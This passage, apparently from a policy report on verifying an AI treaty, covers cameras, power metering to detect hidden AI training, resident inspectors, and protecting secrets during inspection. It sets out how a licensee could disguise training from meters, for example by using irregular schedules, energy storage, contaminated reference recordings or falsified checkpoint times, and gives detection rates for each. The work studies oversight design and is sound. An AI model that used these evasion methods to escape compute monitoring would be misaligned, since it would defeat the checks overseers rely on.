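On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites (Gambrell 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that its cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant would be removed. This affected 27 cameras. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, about 40 others stayed because they came under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, not the 2015 deal.

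Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated that inspectors had three to four weeks to reinstall the equipment. If they did so, and the old recordings stayed under seal, they might still be able to check Iran's declarations for consistency. After a longer gap, they would need much stricter inspections.

Inspectors could not fill the gap later by counting. Suppose Iran had made 600 rotor tubes while the cameras were off, moved 100 to another site and declared the other 500. Inspectors could count the 500 tubes, but they would have no earlier figure to show that 100 were missing. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reported Grossi's warning that Iran could build centrifuges and send them to unknown locations.

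A three-week gap in monitoring would be too long for an AI inspectorate. At its declared speed, the example facility could finish the largest run its licence allows in little more than half that time, and inspectors would have nothing to count afterwards. The simplest rule would require the licensee to stop the chips whenever monitoring failed and restart them only when it worked again. A second meter with its own power supply would make such stoppages rare. Inspectors should also keep a copy of the recordings outside the country, so that damage at one site could not destroy them all. The treaty itself should require states to accept the equipment, because a state can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement much more easily than from a treaty.

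### Watching the footage

Cameras record far more than people can watch. In a room in Luxembourg, inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, review footage from installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes an AI tool that inspectors trained to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. It can cut the number of events people have to review over six months from 700 to 11.

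The Centre, the European Commission's research service, built the tool and says the tool still finds every relevant event, but gives no error rate. Inspectors could estimate one by watching a random sample of the events the tool rejects, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If they watched 50 of the 689 rejected events and found nothing relevant, they could be 95% confident only that the tool had missed fewer than about 40 relevant events.

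At an AI facility, cameras would be most useful at the doors, the spare-parts store and the repair bench, where someone might carry a chip in or out. They would be less useful in the computer hall, because the machines there look the same whatever they are calculating.

### Finding the rhythm of training

A chip's electricity use changes with its work. Ansari considered power metering ready for coarse detection of AI training, but pointed out in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for it. Two studies provided some that autumn.

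Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a regular rhythm in power use as a sign of training. When many chips train one model together, they all calculate for a moment and then exchange results before the next step. They use roughly 30% less power during the exchange, so the building's consumption rises and falls about once a second. Power use also fluctuates when chips run a finished model for many users, but not at regular intervals.

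The beat drifts because each training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to track a tone as its frequency changes. They divided five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured the strength of each frequency in each piece. A program then found the strongest path of frequencies across the pieces, with a penalty for sudden jumps. If the path stood out clearly enough, they classified the workload as training.

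Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. In each simulation, one large job had 90% of the facility's peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the program had to classify it. They used 200 five-minute traces of each type and set the threshold so that 1% of the inference traces caused a false alarm.

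| Drift in the rhythm | Training detected by following the tone | Training detected by looking for a fixed tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| Small (0.1 cycles per second) | 100% | 59% |
| Moderate (0.4 cycles per second) | 100% | 23% |

At the largest drift they tested, 1.5 cycles per second, following the tone still detected 96% of the training.

An ordinary electricity meter would be too slow for this. A suitable meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the rise and fall in power largely cancelled out and detection dropped to 32%.

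Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Most hid very little. Only an extremely irregular work schedule hid many runs, and the strongest version concealed 73% of the five-minute windows. But inspectors would watch for much longer than that. When they combined the evidence from successive windows, Kimpson and colleagues caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Almost all of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped however long the meter ran.

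In tests on a small language model, training with the disguise also took 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the same were true of a run the size of R-1, the licensee would need about 402,000 chip-hours instead of 208,300, and would have to hide all of them in the computing account. Nobody has tested whether the increase is as large for big models.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of these results because Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real data, whereas the simulated training follows published measurements. Innocent work can also have a beat. When they tested more elaborate detectors on five loads that merely resembled training, including user requests arriving in regular bursts, every detector mistook each load for training at least 97% of the time. A large enough energy store could also smooth out the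 beat, and a data centre might install one just to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the store and the chips.

### Recognising permitted work

The alternative is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on real hardware, though only one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model with 168 million weights. A probe clamped to the chip's supply cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours and fitted a detector to three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson then used separate recordings of text generation and idling to set the alarm threshold.

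The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. This figure may be optimistic because the windows came from the recordings Kimpson used to develop the method. A fairer test of the monitor used a day of recordings that Kimpson had set aside. That day included 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between periods of declared text generation. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, although 47 began while an alarm was already on.

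There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle, and only about 28 minutes were text generation. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six an hour during text generation. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,700 a day at a facility with 1,000 chips.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a conventional classifier on labelled examples of training and other work. It also detected all 188 bursts but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. Two classifiers based on another team's recordings were less reliable. One classified all the prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs.

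Kimpson's method depends on reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the licensee's own chips. If they forget to record a permitted activity, they will usually find out quickly because the alarm will go off during that activity. When the reference contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time.

Contamination is harder to notice. Kimpson added training to the recordings used to set the alarm level, making up about 5% of the total. The detector then missed one of the hidden runs entirely, without raising any more alarms on permitted work. An innocent mistake could do even more damage. When the recordings used to set the alarm level included idle time but those used to teach the detector what was normal did not, it missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms.

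Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training and checking whether it raises an alarm. This test exposed the monitor with the missing idle time, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training. The contaminated monitor passed because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, even though it missed the hidden run. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording sessions and know exactly what the chip is doing. They also need several sessions, because a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

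### At a laboratory that may train

Both studies were about detecting training on chips that should not be used for it. At a licensed facility, R-1 would produce the same rhythm as a forbidden run with similar steps on the same number of chips, so detecting the rhythm would not show whether a run was legal.

Inspectors would need to use total energy to tell how large a run was, and total energy is weak evidence for a facility's account of its computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that energy readings from an A100 chip could not rule out hidden work greater than the chip's entire declared capacity. The upper bound on hidden work fell to about 6% only when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and several other favourable assumptions held.

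Adding R-1 to the reference recordings would not solve the problem either. In Kimpson's experiment, once training made up 7% of the recordings that defined normal work, the detector no longer flagged a separate full training run. A reference that includes permitted training may therefore cause the detector to miss forbidden training. A laboratory that starts several experiments a week would also need new recordings every few days.

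The meters can still help inspectors check the timetable. R-1 should occupy 500 chips for about 17 days in the 16-bit format, with four pauses for tests. Its 1.25 million steps would take 1.2 seconds each, so the power readings should show about 0.83 cycles a second, within the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. Nobody has yet tested whether a meter can confirm a declared step rate in this way.

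| Declared fact | Evidence between visits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No chips left their servers | Intact seals; footage of the doors and repair bench | What the chips calculated |
| 17 servers were off all month | Seals on their disconnected power supplies | What the other 108 servers did |
| R-1 ran for 17 days with four pauses | The times at which the rhythm started and stopped | Which model the chips trained |
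| The hall was closed for maintenance all weekend | Low, steady power use | Whether the chips had another power supply |
| The chips only ran finished models for a week | No training rhythm | Whether the licensee later trained a model on the output |

Neither study tested reinforcement learning, whose rhythm may be slower or less regular than that of R-1.

A trustworthy timetable would also make R-1's own records harder to falsify. At 1.2 seconds a step, the licensee would save a checkpoint every two minutes. Suppose it interrupted R-1 for an hour each night to train something else on the same chips. The meter would show training all night, but there would be an hour's gap between two checkpoints. To hide the gap, the licensee would have to give false times for the checkpoints on either side. Inspectors could prevent that by requiring the licensee to send them each checkpoint's hash as soon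 as it saved the checkpoint.

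## Resident inspectors: duties, numbers and record

If a meter fails at the example facility, the licensee has to stop its chips until the monitoring works again. If the nearest inspector is two days' travel away, the facility loses 48,000 chip-hours, nearly a quarter of the total R-1 needs. A resident inspector, who works permanently at one site, could look at the meter within the hour. Residents can also watch repairs, talk to staff, and ask about oddities too small to justify sending someone from headquarters.

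The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974 and launched the full programme in 1978, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Scher cites the programme as a precedent for placing full-time auditors in organisations whose legitimate work resembles forbidden AI research. As an alternative, he considers requiring these organisations to keep records and hand them over on request, which would be easier to introduce but would give weaker evidence.

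### A resident's day, month and year

NRC residents spend part of their time keeping up with what is happening at the plant. *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, describes how they do this. They walk through the control room looking for alarms, unexpected settings and worsening trends. They read the logs several times a week, attend planning meetings, and tour the plant, concentrating on areas they have not entered during other inspections. They also screen every entry in the licensee's system for reporting problems. If a single issue needs more than about half an hour, they switch to a formal inspection procedure. The NRC allots 754 hours a year to this routine at a site with one reactor, or about 14 hours a week.

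A resident at the example facility could begin the day by reading the overnight alarms and confirming that the hashes of R-1's checkpoints had arrived on time. The resident would then walk the machine hall with a list of which servers should be busy, idle or disconnected. The walk could reveal a broken seal, a missing server or a cable that was not on the network diagram, but it would not show what the chips were calculating. At the morning planning meeting, the resident would hear which experiments were about to start, which were late, and which had given surprising results.

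The facility completes about eight small runs a day. The resident would match each run to the licensee's log and compare its chips, times and code version with the meter readings and the committed files. If a technician removed a chip, the resident would read its serial number, watch a test to confirm that it had failed, and reseal the server.

Resident inspectors would close the chip-hour account once a month and ask about any chip-hours left unaccounted for. They would also choose small runs for expert review and take part in the random draw of segments from R-1. If each group of computers in the secured room had 24 chips, the 299 checks on R-1 would take about nine days.

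Resident inspectors at an AI facility could also borrow a test from the NRC, whose residents compare the problems they find with those the licensee has reported. If the inspectors found five errors in the job log and the licensee had reported only one of them, they would have reason to trust the rest of the log less.

Interviews would help inspectors understand what experiments were for. At a laboratory with 60 staff, five interviews a month would reach everyone once a year. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors, but this would discourage researchers from reporting violations that their government had ordered. Staff would need another way to complain. NRC residents already receive safety allegations from plant employees, and an AI inspectorate could put its office where researchers could visit without passing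 their managers.

The yearly work would include counting every chip and checking the building against its design information. At a large nuclear plant, the annual stocktaking can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. Resident inspectors at an AI facility could spread some of the equivalent work over the year by testing a few randomly chosen chips each week, so that the licensee never had to shut down the whole hall.

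### Four precedents

National law requires American plants to accept residents. Under NRC regulations, a licensee must provide office space, with about 23 square metres as a guide, and give the inspectors access to the site. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Under an NRC staffing policy, a site with one or two reactors usually has two residents, and a site with three reactors usually has three. The NRC had about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel plants and construction sites.

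The NRC increased the number of resident inspectors as it learned what the job required. In the early trial, two inspectors covered four reactor sites between them, according to a congressional audit reproduced in LegiStorm's *Is It Working*. After a 1977 study, the NRC assigned residents to 20 sites. It later planned for 174 residents because it thought some sites needed more than one.

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) calls on-site inspection the "most effective and preferred method", though the agency is judging its own work. An NRC employee quoted by Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The residents' contribution is hard to measure because every American plant has them, leaving no comparison group.

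The IAEA's right to station inspectors at a plant comes from its agreement with the state, which also limits how much routine inspection the agency may do. For a plant that handles plutonium, the IAEA's model agreement of 1972 sets the yearly maximum:

*inspector-days = 30 × √E*

*E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. An inspector-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. For Rokkasho's planned 6,600 kg of plutonium a year, the formula would allow 2,437 inspector-days. Staffing one post around the clock takes three inspector-days every 24 hours, or 1,095 a year, so the limit is enough for about two such posts. The limit rises with the square root of *E*, so a plant four times as large is allowed only twice as much inspection.

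Plutonium remained hard to measure at Japan's older plant at Tokai, even though IAEA inspectors were present whenever the plant was separating it. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of about 206 kg in the plant's accounts over 25 years, which it later revised to 59 kg. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted the material. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to take safeguarded material but never did. The inspectors may have deterred others, or states may have found it easier to build secret sites.

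OPCW teams had a simpler task at the plants that destroyed chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention entitled them to be present throughout. They confirmed what entered the plant and checked that the process destroyed it, using their own observations and instruments on site. By July 2023 the member states had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. But inspectors at a destruction plant cannot find weapons that never arrive there. After the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, its investigators held Syrian forces responsible for further chemical attacks.

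The fourth precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's.

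The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the factory. They watched the fence and the gate, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and opened a limited number of missile canisters each year. The Americans also installed an X-ray machine to see inside the canisters. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent out several missiles before the two sides had agreed how to use the machine, and the dispute took weeks to settle. Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001, and inspectors had found no banned missiles leaving either plant.

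Russia later broke the treaty with a different missile. Baker notes that the United States took about five years from the start of that missile's development to accuse Russia. A team at the gate of one factory could not have seen a missile built at another.

| Precedent | Legal basis | Inspectors on site | Access | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | National law | Usually two or three | The plant, its staff and its problem reports | Found faults that licensees missed, but missed serious corrosion at Davis-Besse |
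| IAEA at reprocessing plants | Agreement with the state | Up to 2,437 inspector-days a year for a plant of Rokkasho's size | Agreed measuring points, samples and records | No known diversion of a significant quantity, but a large shortfall in Tokai's accounts |
| OPCW at destruction plants | Chemical Weapons Convention | A team throughout destruction | The destruction process | Verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles |
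| Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna | INF Treaty | Up to 30 at each plant | The gate and the fence | Found no banned missiles leaving |

Baker suggests portal monitoring at chip factories, where undeclared chips would have to leave through a gate. It would also help at the doors of a licensed facility's machine hall. Inspectors would still need access to the laboratory, because the forbidden product would be a file, which need not pass through a door, and because they need to know how the licensee made the models it declares.

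### National inspectors and treaty inspectors

The NRC's residents do the broadest job of the four, so their routine is the most useful model for an AI facility. But they inspect for safety, and plant owners also want to avoid accidents, so the NRC can rely heavily on self-reporting. Much of a resident's routine starts from the plant's own problem reports, and licensees also supply the NRC's figures on plant performance. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could not rely on such reports to reveal a forbidden experiment, because a laboratory deliberately running one would not report it.

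If a government ordered a laboratory to break an AI treaty, its national inspectors would have to report their own employer. A government can also weaken its inspectorate without breaking any treaty. In March 2026 Nilsen reported an NRC proposal to cut total inspection hours at nuclear plants by 40%, though officials said it would not affect resident inspectors. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) that September asked whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on independent oversight.

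International inspectors do not depend on one government in this way, but they have less power. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, while the IAEA and the OPCW report to their member states. A state can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

A licensed AI facility could have both national and international resident inspectors. The national inspectors would deal with electrical faults, fire and accidents, and could act immediately. The international team would check compliance with the licence and report to the inspectorate. It could use the national inspectors' observations as leads, but would have to verify them just as it would verify the licensee's.

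### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had developed over several years, even though the plant had resident inspectors.

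The General Accounting Office, which carried out investigations for the US Congress, found in its May 2004 report, *Nuclear Regulation*, that the residents knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with boric acid. They did not realise that these could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised it. NRC staff told the investigators that the agency would probably have acted to shut the plant if they had known. The NRC had also inspected the plant less because it considered the operator a good performer.

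An NRC task force had already reported in September 2002. It blamed the agency, the company and the wider industry for failing to follow up on earlier experience with similar problems, and found that the company had given safety too little attention. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC.

Senior officials had missed a further chance to find the damage. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for the check, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. More resident inspectors would not have changed that decision, which the NRC's inspector general attributed largely to a wish to reduce the financial impact on the company.

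The NRC added guidance on monitoring coolant leaks to the residents' routine in May 2004. Residents now pay extra attention when a leak from an unknown source exceeds 0.1 gallons a minute, a tenth of the limit that applied at Davis-Besse.

An AI inspector could miss a warning in a similar way. Suppose R-1's model reached its expected level of performance after half the planned training. A generalist might see only a successful experiment, while a specialist would ask whether the researchers had found a better training method and left it out of their report. Residents should therefore send their routine observations, including those that seem harmless, to specialists elsewhere.

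The inspectorate would also need to track small discrepancies. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells managers to make sure that inspectors do not chart or analyse minor issues. This may stop inspectors from burdening a nuclear plant with trivia, but it would be a mistake at an AI facility, because a year's chart might show that small daily errors in the chip-hour account always favoured the licensee.

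### Rotation and over-familiarity

Residents need good relations with the people they inspect, which can make it harder to report them. The NRC (1997) described the objectivity of its residents as a primary concern since the programme began. Its current rules define objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the licensee.

NRC residents typically live in the community around the plant. The agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose earlier relationships with staff or contractors. A manager should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Each resident also spends at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers ask licensees for feedback too, which can expose a hostile inspector but also lets licensees complain about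 inspectors who are merely thorough.

Rotation limits how long these relationships can develop. In 2022 the NRC's public guidance gave a maximum of seven years at any one plant. For residents at certain nuclear fuel plants, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) raised the limit from seven years to ten in June 2026. Longer postings save money on training and relocation, and inspectors who know a plant well are more likely to notice changes, but the extra years also give friendships more time to form.

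The best posting length is probably shorter at an AI facility, because equipment and research methods change faster and knowledge of the site goes out of date sooner. The NRC usually allows about three months for an outgoing resident to hand over to a successor. With three-year postings, that overlap would add about 8% to staffing. Limiting how long inspectors can work for the inspectorate as a whole could be more damaging. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years of service, and has had to rehire former inspectors to recover their expertise.

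The inspectorate could also test its residents. With the laboratory director's agreement, headquarters could arrange an unregistered run or leave a seal broken, then see whether the residents reported it. If they noticed but didn't report it, the inspectorate would know the problem was their objectivity, not their training.

### Residents or surprise visits

Unannounced visits would cost less than resident inspectors and bring in people who have no friends at the site. They have worked well in nuclear inspection where the evidence takes time to remove. At centrifuge plants, an arrangement negotiated by six countries and completed in 1983 lets the IAEA enter the machine hall within two hours of asking. An operator secretly making highly enriched uranium would need longer than that to reconnect the pipes and hide the evidence.

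Someone at an AI laboratory could stop a forbidden job in seconds while visiting inspectors waited at the gate, and the inspectors would then find the chips doing permitted work. Even if they could see every job that ran on the day of their visit, they would miss most violations. Inspectors who came on one random day in each 30-day month would have about a 40% chance of catching a 12-day run, a 10% chance of catching a three-day run, and a 3% chance of catching a three-hour run of 10^22 FLOP.

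The meters and checkpoint hashes would have to reveal such a run, because residents would not catch it by walking past the chips either. Residents could then ask for an explanation while the logs were fresh and the people who ran the job were still in the building. They would also know which alarms were common and which technician usually replaced chips, and they could witness every repair. Visiting inspectors would have to rely on the licensee's account of any repair made since their last trip.

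But residents can leave gaps too. At the fuel plants, the NRC allows up to ten consecutive working days without any inspector on site, a limit it raised from six in June 2025. With the weekends at either end, that could be 16 days, long enough for the example facility to complete the largest run its licence allows. The NRC also expects only 50 hours of inspection a year at each fuel plant during nights, weekends and holidays, which is little more than 1% of the more than 4,300 hours in those periods. It tells inspectors to avoid a predictable pattern, which helps, but a computer hall can do as much work at night as during the day.

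The best arrangement would combine resident inspectors, who follow the facility from day to day, with visiting teams that arrive unannounced a few times a year. The visiting teams would check the residents' work as well as the licensee's.

### Staff and cost

After holidays, illness and training, one person works about 1,750 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so staffing one post round the clock takes five people. The size of the rest of the team depends mainly on how many experiments the laboratory runs and how much its equipment changes. The example facility might need ten inspectors.

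| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Monitoring room, one post day and night | 5 |
| Tours, meetings, interviews and complaints | 2 |
| Review of code, data and experiments | 2 |
| Chips, power and networks | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** |

If pay, housing, travel and training came to $250,000 per person, a team of ten inspectors would cost $2.5 million a year. That is about 8% of the price of the facility's 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million at the price in the MIRI draft. The true cost would be higher because the team would also need laboratories, software and analysts at headquarters. The IAEA's regular budget for verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €545,000 for each of its 275 core inspectors. At that rate, ten inspectors would cost about €5.5 million a year.

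Ten resident inspectors working 220 days each would spend 2,200 days a year at one AI laboratory. That is about a sixth of the roughly 14,000 days a year that IAEA staff spent in the field worldwide in the early 2020s, though still slightly below the maximum for a plant like Rokkasho.

The OPCW is smaller, with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Before the pandemic it inspected 241 industrial sites a year, mostly in visits of a few days. An AI inspectorate covering ten licensed facilities would need 100 resident inspectors, which an organisation of either size could manage.

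The inspectorate could not place residents at every large data centre. Baker (2023) estimated inspection costs for 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, assuming that inspectors would visit rather than be resident. Stationing ten residents at each would require 1,000 to 10,000 inspectors, up to 36 times the IAEA's core group. This is a good reason to keep the number of licensed facilities small.

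The obvious way to save money is to replace the night post with residents taking turns on call, which might shrink the team to six or seven. This would be reasonable once the meters had proved reliable and the chips stopped automatically when monitoring failed. During the first year, when nobody would know which alarms mattered, keeping someone in the room overnight would be safer.

Office help is a cheaper way to free inspectors' time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes an audit in which most NRC residents felt they had the right training and were focused on their duties. But their office assistants could work only ten hours a week, and residents said 15 to 20 hours would leave them more time for inspection.

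### Finding qualified inspectors

The NRC recruits residents from the US Navy's nuclear programme, the nuclear industry and universities, then trains them itself. An AI inspectorate would have fewer people to choose from. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, and companies would compete for the best of them.

A prohibition would make more researchers available, however. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it depends on how seriously states enforce the ban. If 20,000 people do such work now and the effort falls to 10%, about 18,000 of them will need other work. The inspectorate could staff ten facilities with fewer than 1% of them. Before a treaty takes effect, the most relevant experience would come from government testing institutes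 and from evaluators inside AI companies.

Former researchers would understand the experiments but might be inspecting old colleagues. The inspectorate could bar them from inspecting their previous employers' laboratories and stop them from joining a licensee for several years after they stop working as inspectors. It would also need electronics technicians, accountants and investigators, who are easier to find and have less reason to want a job at the laboratory.

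Inspectors' training has to match their site. The audit described by the Union of Concerned Scientists found that a trainee preparing for one type of reactor attended a course on another, while a course on the right type was running at the same training centre. The NRC also has a board test whether candidates can apply their training in simulated field situations. An AI inspectorate could build a small practice facility with altered logs, dummy chips and a hidden training run, and require candidates to find them.

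Resident inspectors' work will change if AI systems carry out more of the research. Scher expects these systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A facility might then start hundreds of experiments a day, and the staff residents interview might not know why an AI system chose a particular one. Residents would need their own AI tools to review that many experiments, and specialists who could tell when the tools were wrong.

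## Giving inspectors access without giving away secrets or independence

An inspector who reads R-1's code to see whether it uses a forbidden training method also learns how the licensee trains its models. The finished model is even easier to take, because R-1's 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 20 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it. Staff conversations are sensitive too, since a remark about why an experiment worked could help a rival laboratory.

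A leak of secrets from a licensed facility would cost the company money. It would also undermine the treaty, because the licence is meant to keep dangerous methods inside one building. The licensee therefore has a good reason to limit what inspectors see, but it could use the same reason to hide a violation. Inspectors who depend on the licensee's goodwill for access may also become reluctant to ask awkward questions.

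### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this conflict through managed access, in which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate a way to answer the inspectors' question without exposing unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

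The state can also ask inspectors to pick a set number of rooms at random instead of entering them all. This protects secrets but makes violations easier to miss. If inspectors may open 10 of 40 locked rooms, and one of the 40 contains undeclared servers, they have a 25% chance of finding them.

A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can similarly request managed access to protect commercial secrets, site security or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. But the arrangements may not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

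Some of this would transfer easily to an AI laboratory. Staff could cover whiteboards and log off their computers while inspectors counted chips. Training code is harder to protect because it may be both the secret and the main evidence, whereas a chemical plant can cover its control panel and still let inspectors take a sample from a pipe. The rule about individual inspectors is more useful here, since one or two specialists could read the code in a secured room and tell their colleagues only whether it complied with the licence.

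Those specialists would need strict duties of confidentiality. Under the Convention, inspectors must not record information they come across by accident that has no bearing on compliance. OPCW staff also sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. For a method that makes dangerous AI cheaper to build, the duty of secrecy should last at least as long as the prohibition.

### Yes-or-no answers

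An information barrier is equipment that makes a sensitive measurement and shows inspectors only agreed information, as the CIVET system does for nuclear warheads. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on barriers that would let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. A computer would compare radiation readings from a closed container with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and show the inspector only a green or red light.

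The owner of the plutonium might worry that the equipment was recording secrets, and the inspectors might worry that the light would turn green whatever was in the container. One remedy is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which one to take away and dismantle. The owner keeps the unit that made the measurement.

An AI inspectorate could use an information barrier to check whether a model's test score exceeds the licence limit, or whether the stored weights match the last recorded hash. It would have to restrict the number of questions, because inspectors could combine the answers to work out a secret. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions about a training program can identify one setting out of 1,024.

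A barrier also reports only the results of checks that somebody planned in advance. An inspector reading a log might notice a strange file name and ask about it, but a barrier programmed to check a test score would never reveal the file. Barriers therefore suit routine checks on weights and scores, while a person with wider access is needed to investigate an unexplained result.

### Choosing and rejecting inspectors

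Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a state can object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any later time. The agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its board. A state can legitimately use this right to keep out someone it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, without having to prove it in public.

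In September 2023, Iran used this right to remove about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to the country, according to Grossi, the IAEA's head. The safeguards agreement allowed this, so he could only protest and ask Iran to reconsider.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states less freedom to reject inspectors. A state normally has 30 days to reject an inspector on the OPCW's list, and a later objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the named team. An AI treaty could also require a rejected resident inspector to stay until a replacement arrives. Otherwise, a state could leave the example facility without expert code review by rejecting just two people.

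### Espionage and the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended heavily on American surveillance flights and on experts lent and paid by governments. Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began, with American help, to listen to Iraqi security forces' communications to learn how. But the units that hid evidence also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him.

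American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. In March the Washington Post reported that American operatives had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling UNSCOM. American officials said they had been helping the inspectors find concealed weapons. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied it had spied for any country.

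The reports were only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years, and the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave other governments reason to believe it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its own staff and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them inspection findings in return.

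Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they left. American and British forces invaded the following March, and investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Nobody can know whether continuous inspections would have prevented the war, but they would have given governments much better evidence about what weapons Iraq still had.

An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable to this kind of misuse. It would probably recruit many of its experts from the United States and China, the main countries under inspection, and a network tap could easily be used for spying. The licensee should therefore be able to examine every device before inspectors install it. The inspectorate should employ its own staff and forbid them to share findings with their home governments.

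### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

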